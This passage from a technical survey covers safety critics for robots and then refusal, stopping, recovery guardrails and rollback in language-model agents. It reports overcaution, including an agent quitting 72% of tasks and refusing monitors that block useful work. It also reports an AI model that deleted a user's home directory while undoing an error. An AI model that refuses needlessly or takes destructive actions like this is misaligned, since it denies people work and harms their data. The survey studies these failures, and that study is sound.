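The critic calculates its uncertainty from three of its four outputs, as b / (v × (a − 1)). The output v represents the strength of the evidence behind the risk estimate, while a and b describe how noisy that evidence is. With a = 3 and b = 1, raising v from 1 to 10 lowers the uncertainty from 0.5, which would trigger a recovery on the USB task, to 0.05, which would not. To check that the uncertainty reflects experience, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of a set of 200 runs from one failure-prone region. The uncertainty fell each time they added data.

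The second threshold required extra calibration, but across the three tasks, using both thresholds led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone.

But 50 failures allow only a rough estimate of how often the alarm will miss one. If a threshold misses 5 of the 50, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%, at 95% confidence. The miss rate can also rise when conditions change. On the USB task, the critic detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects or rearranged the cables. On the nut task, detection fell from 66% to 48%.

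SEVI therefore automates the choice of thresholds but requires data collection instead. Besides the 100 calibration runs, it used 150 recovery demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. A person had to produce these demonstrations by steering the robot back when it was close to failing.

Some calibration methods don't need data from failed runs. Shithil and Liu mention FAIL-Detect, a monitoring method that uses only successful runs and applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds with a known error rate. For example, a designer could record the highest alarm score in each of 50 successful runs and use the 46th lowest as the threshold. The chance that a new successful run triggers a false alarm is then at most 10%, if it comes from the same conditions as the recorded runs.

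This kind of calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures, so it does not show whether the alarm will come in time for a recovery. It can also become less reliable as the robot learns, because the policy changes and new runs gradually stop resembling the recorded ones.

### A critic without a discount

When every step carries some risk, an ordinary safety critic needs a discount to distinguish between states. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them without one by measuring how quickly the chance of staying safe shrinks.

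Suppose a robot stands on one of three cells in a row, with a drop at each end. At every step it moves left, moves right or stays put, each with probability 1/3. It will eventually fall, but it is safer in the middle. The chance that it is still on the cells after ten steps is 13.7% if it starts in the middle and 9.7% if it starts on either outer cell. Each further step multiplies both chances by about 0.80, so the chance from an outer cell stays at 0.71 times the chance from the middle.

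The factor of 0.80, called the dominant eigenvalue, measures the long-term safety of the robot's policy as a whole, and a value closer to 1 means a safer policy. The ratings of 1 for the middle cell and 0.71 for the outer cells form the dominant eigenfunction, which gives the long-term safety of each state relative to the others. A version that covers pairs of states and actions can serve as a safety critic.

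To find both, a program can rate every cell 1, then repeatedly replace each rating with the average rating one step later (counting a fall as 0) and rescale the results so that the highest is 1 again. In the example, the outer cells' rating goes from 1 to 0.667, 0.714 and 0.706, and soon settles at 0.707. The factor needed for rescaling settles at 0.80. Jang and colleagues train a neural network similarly, with a loss function that is lowest when the ratings and the factor are consistent.

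In reinforcement learning, the designer sets a target for the factor, and training penalises the policy when its predicted safety shrinks faster than the target allows. Jang and colleagues used a target of 1 on four simulated tasks. A two-legged runner had to keep its body low, a hopping robot had to keep its body high, a lander had to limit its speed and tilt, and a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on a plate. The method balanced reward and safety better than the three other methods tested.

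They used one set of parameters for all four tasks and set the weight on each part of the critic's loss to 1. This is good evidence that a single setting can work on fairly different simulated robots. But a target of 1 means no loss of safety, which is impossible if some risk is unavoidable. The penalty weight then keeps growing, as a Lagrange multiplier does when the cost limit is zero. Jang and colleagues report that their penalty weight grew large enough to enforce the constraint.

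Jang and colleagues introduced a new parameter when they applied the critic to a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposed 50 actions at each step, and the critic ranked them. Jang and colleagues then tuned the rank of the chosen action instead of the discount, trying several ranks on the robot with 20 runs for each. The tenth-ranked action worked best. They attribute the top-ranked action's weaker results to a greater risk of picking actions unlike those in the training data. Since they used the same runs to choose the best rank and to measure its performance, its results may be somewhat too favourable.

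This test required 203 recorded failures in addition to 150 successes. Jang and colleagues identified four types of failure, such as a poor grip that spills almonds during lifting, and made sure at least 50 recordings showed each type. If a designer overlooks a type of failure, the critic could be unable to recognise it.

The theory behind EigenSafe assumes that the robot can get from any part of the safe set to any other part before it fails. Jang and colleagues consider this realistic because random disturbances move a robot around. But the assumption does not hold if a robot can enter a region from which it cannot return, as in the example of the dry floor and the ice. In that example, the safe room is rated 1, the starting point 0.95 and the ice 0. The rating of 0 is correct in that a robot on the ice is certain to fall eventually. But if some actions on the ice could delay the fall,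 they would also be rated 0, so the critic could not distinguish them from the others.

### Limiting reward by the safety margin

Another way to avoid a penalty weight is to compare reward and safety directly. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy on a joint value. When γ is close to 1, this value is approximately the smaller of the agent's expected future reward and its safety value. The safety value is the smallest margin from failure on the path ahead, and is positive if the agent will stay safe.

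The agent can increase the joint value only by raising whichever is smaller, the expected reward or the safety value, so the method needs no weight to combine them. Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges in problems with finitely many states and actions, provided the program updates the safety value much faster than the joint value. They also report almost no violations after training on simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances.

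However, the comparison makes sense only if both numbers are on a similar scale. Suppose a car's expected future reward is 50 points and the program measures its margin in metres. The car gives priority to safety until it can stop with more than 50 metres to spare. If the program measures the margin in centimetres, half a metre is enough. The safety value has the same sign in both cases, so the same states count as safe, but the car drives much closer to the wall in the second.

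Rao and colleagues handle this by including a scaling function in the margin to make it comparable in scale to the task's rewards. The choice of scale affects the balance between caution and reward, much as a penalty weight would. The method also still has a discount factor, γ, and the sign of the safety value is guaranteed to identify the safe states only as γ approaches 1.

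## Refusal, undoing and recovery in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a text description of its situation and replies with an action, such as a payment, a click on a web page or a steering command. A stumbling robot may have no safe action left, but a language-model agent seems to have one in every state, since it can refuse, stop or ask a person what to do. If so, these agents automatically satisfy the premise behind SQRL.

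### The case for refusal

Whether refusal is always safe depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models sets a few hard constraints, such as never assisting an attack with biological weapons. These constraints restrict only Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent attacks by others, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. If failure means breaking a hard constraint, there are no doomed states. But Anthropic adds that refusal can conflict with its other aims for Claude, and that refusing too much has serious drawbacks.

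Experiments also support refusal. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models the option to quit in 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but incomplete. In one task, the agent was told to send a user's whole Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two. Without a quit option, the agent sent everything to the first address. With explicit rules about when to quit, it stopped and asked which address was right, because a Bitcoin transfer is irreversible.

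These rules raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score improved most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and the model quit 72% of the tasks.

However, the scoring favours quitting. It rates the risk of the agent's tool calls, so it does not penalise harm caused by inaction. The experiment is good evidence that quitting prevents harmful actions, but it could not have detected cases where quitting was harmful.

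### When stopping causes harm

Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts and stops after the withdrawal but before the deposit. The safe action is now to finish the transfer or reverse it, and a refusal does neither. Anthropic's guidance addresses this problem by comparing Claude to a surgeon, who should turn down a worrying operation beforehand instead of abandoning it halfway.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, has a stricter rule. An agent should halt immediately if it discovers partway through a task that continuing would cause unforeseen harm. Halting is right when the half-finished state is harmless, but it can be wrong partway through a bank transfer.

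For a robot, even the meaning of "stop" is unclear. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, 2026) studied simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They let the original model begin a prohibited task, then handed control to a version trained not to perform it. Some of these versions never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on in every run when they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

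The proposed method, SAFI, trains the model to hold still and keep its grip. After a handover, the original model completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs and had physical incidents, such as drops, in 12.1%. SAFI reduced completions to 1.3% and eliminated incidents. Another method, which trained the model to move away from the prohibited actions, reduced completions to 11.7% but raised incidents to 27.5%.

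Before training, Liu and colleagues checked whether holding still was safe in each task and applied SAFI only to tasks where it was. The results therefore show that a model can learn a safe way to stop if one exists, but not that one always exists.

### A guardrail that can recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out that an AI system that refuses to steer a moving car around an obstacle can cause a crash. Their paper, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, applies the reachability methods described earlier to language-model agents.

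They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, instead of by whether the agent's text looks harmful. As in those methods, the designer supplies a margin, but the sign is reversed, so it is positive within the limits and negative after a failure.

The agent has only a text description of the world, so the guardrail works with a latent state z, the model's internal encoding of recent observations and actions. The latent safe set is the viability kernel expressed in terms of these latent states. It contains every z from which the best policy keeps the future margin at or above zero.

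A description z may leave out something important, so it could represent both a viable state and a doomed one. A cautious version of the definition then requires the policy to be safe in every state that z could represent. For simplicity, Pandya and colleagues assume that each z corresponds to a single state.

Their guardrail has a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between them. The monitor estimates Q(z, a), the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a and the best recovery follows. If Q is positive, the program executes the agent's proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback policy's action, the one with the highest Q. An ordinary guardrail has only a monitor, so it can only block the output.

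### Training the guardrail

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that they trained further by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A language model gives a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). ReGuard's training turns these scores into values of Q.

Training uses the discounted reachability equation with γ = 0.99. It applies the discount only when an action is complete, because the world does not change while the model is writing.

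A model trained only for safety can start to produce gibberish. To prevent this, the program restricts the choice at each step to the original model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability. The usual remedy, a penalty for departing from the original model, would shift the values of Q, and the sign of Q would no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task. The guardrail can protect other language models without access to their weights.

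### Results in driving

In the first test, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of a track. It moved at a constant speed and could only steer left, steer right or go straight, so stopping was not an option. Each system first drove the car by itself:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with access to the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
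| Single-step training, judged against that controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Single-step training, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two single-step systems learned from a judge's rating of each answer instead of from what happened later. They did well only when the judge could already identify the right action. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for this task, so their results are weak evidence about what newer models could do.

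Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models driving in simulation. They compared it with a monitor, modelled on the widely used guardrail Llama Guard, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. When this monitor raised an alarm, the simulation ended.

The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because refusing ended the simulation before a crash could be counted. With it, the car reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail. ReGuard, which recovers instead of refusing, had the highest success rate with all three models.

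Adding a recovery policy to the refusing monitor did not help much, even when that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs by itself. The distances in the test explain this result. The car travels 5 metres between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 metres, and each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres. A car heading for the centre of an obstacle must therefore start turning at least 8.4 metres from its edge. A monitor that looks one step ahead raises the alarm only within the last 5 metres, when no recovery policy can prevent the crash. ReGuard's monitor looks further ahead and is trained together with the fallback policy.

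ReGuard's monitor still overestimated the chance of recovery. When the program allowed a proposed action and the fallback policy then failed to keep the car safe, the monitor had rated that action unsafe only 56% of the time.

### Results in shopping and driver assistance

The second test used a simulated shopping site. The agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 but could remove at most five items before checkout, so removing cheap items first could make success impossible. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without the safety training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

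In this test, checkout happens whether or not the agent has fixed the cart, so an agent that refuses to act overspends. Refusing to pay would usually be safe in a real shop, but only if the purchase cannot go ahead without the agent.

In the third test, the guardrail offered spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver. One version of the driver did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent.

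| Driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure without ReGuard | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Needs urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

These figures come from runs in which ReGuard gave advice only when its monitor rated the driver's intended action unsafe. The second driver still failed in more than half of the runs, although the guardrail had identified the right action and had been instructed to use urgent language. When an agent can act only through a person, recovery also depends on how that person responds.

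### What the guardrail presupposes

The designer has to write a margin function for each domain. This is easy for distances and budgets, but there is no obvious measure of how close an agent is to leaking a secret or ruining someone's reputation. ReGuard also learns one fixed safety requirement. Pandya and colleagues describe guardrails that can adapt to new requirements as future work.

Training also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, because the guardrail learns from failures. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many domains have no such simulator. An agent that handles real email, for example, would need simulated people who react realistically to its messages.

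The guardrail can prevent failure only if the agent starts inside the latent safe set. Even then, ReGuard offers no formal guarantee because it is a learned approximation.

### Taking back text

A language-model agent may be able to undo what it has just done, which a falling robot cannot. The simplest case is deleting text that nobody has read yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained language models to retract harmful passages while writing. The model produces a marker for the type of violation, then a command to delete the last X tokens, and continues with safe text. The display software holds back a little text so that it can delete the passage before the user sees it.

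Another language model supplies the risk signal during training. Sel and colleagues call it a safety critic, but it judges text the model being trained has already written instead of predicting a future failure. The reward is 1 for an answer with no violation or a successful correction, −1 for an uncorrected violation, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and −0.2 for a failed correction.

On a set of harmful requests, ordinary models gave harmful answers 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% after this training. In a separate test, blocking the delete command in a trained model raised its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 18%, so most of the improvement came from the ability to retract text. The critic did not have to be very accurate, since the rate was still only 2% to 4% with one that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%.

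The amount of text held back limits how late a correction can come. If the software holds back 50 tokens and the model retracts 80, the user may already have read the first 30 of them. Retraction also comes too late if another program has already acted on the text, for example by executing a payment command.

### Rolling back and repairing tool use

To undo its work, an agent that uses tools has to restore the outside world as well as its own text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the two. A program can always restore an agent's context, the model's input text, by deleting the later part. How much of the outside world it can restore depends on the actions the agent took.

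In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that restores both an agent's context and the files in its workspace. It saves a checkpoint before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

On 82 long engineering tasks, the language model GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without this system and 87.8% with it. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rollback. An agent restored this way continues from an old description of files that have since changed.

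The study also tested a safety monitor that rejected risky actions without offering a way to recover. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed far fewer tasks under this monitor than with none. This favours recovery over refusal for completing tasks. But the study didn't measure harm, and a lack of progress, rather than a risk signal, triggered rollbacks.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how agents can repair harm after it has occurred. Their agent proposes several recovery plans, and a model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans chooses the best. People judged the results on 50 computer tasks, which included recovering files and stopping malicious programs. The method scored 120 Elo points above an agent without it, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three, and 45 points above an agent that chose plans using a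 written rubric, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons.

Li and colleagues assume that a separate system has already detected the harm. They define a safe state as one in which the agent has repaired the harm as far as possible, which makes it much easier to assume that a safe state is within reach. For example, if an attacker has already copied a password file, an agent can reach a "safe" state by changing the passwords, even though the attacker still has the file.

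### Actions that rollback cannot reach

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The agent must have the authority to write it back without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the last condition even if the agent can delete it from the server.

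They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they placed 115 in the class whose effects are hardest to undo and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of these draft labels with AI assistance. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo, so the draft labels may overstate how easily the tools' effects can be undone.

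AgentRewind similarly cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or any other effect beyond the workspace files. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

Undoing can also cause new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that another person had made since. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a real case in which the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error. An undo command therefore needs the same safety check as any other action.

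An action that nobody can undo has to be checked before it is taken. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that requires a person's approval before any tool call that the agent could not exactly reverse. They applied it to recorded runs, including 29 in which an attacker had manipulated the agent and the harmful action could be identified. The gate would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes data. It caught the 11 additional cases only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak of information.

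The gate would also have interrupted harmless work, with 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 runs. The experiment did not test how people would respond to those requests, and a person who approves them out of habit would not stop a harmful action.
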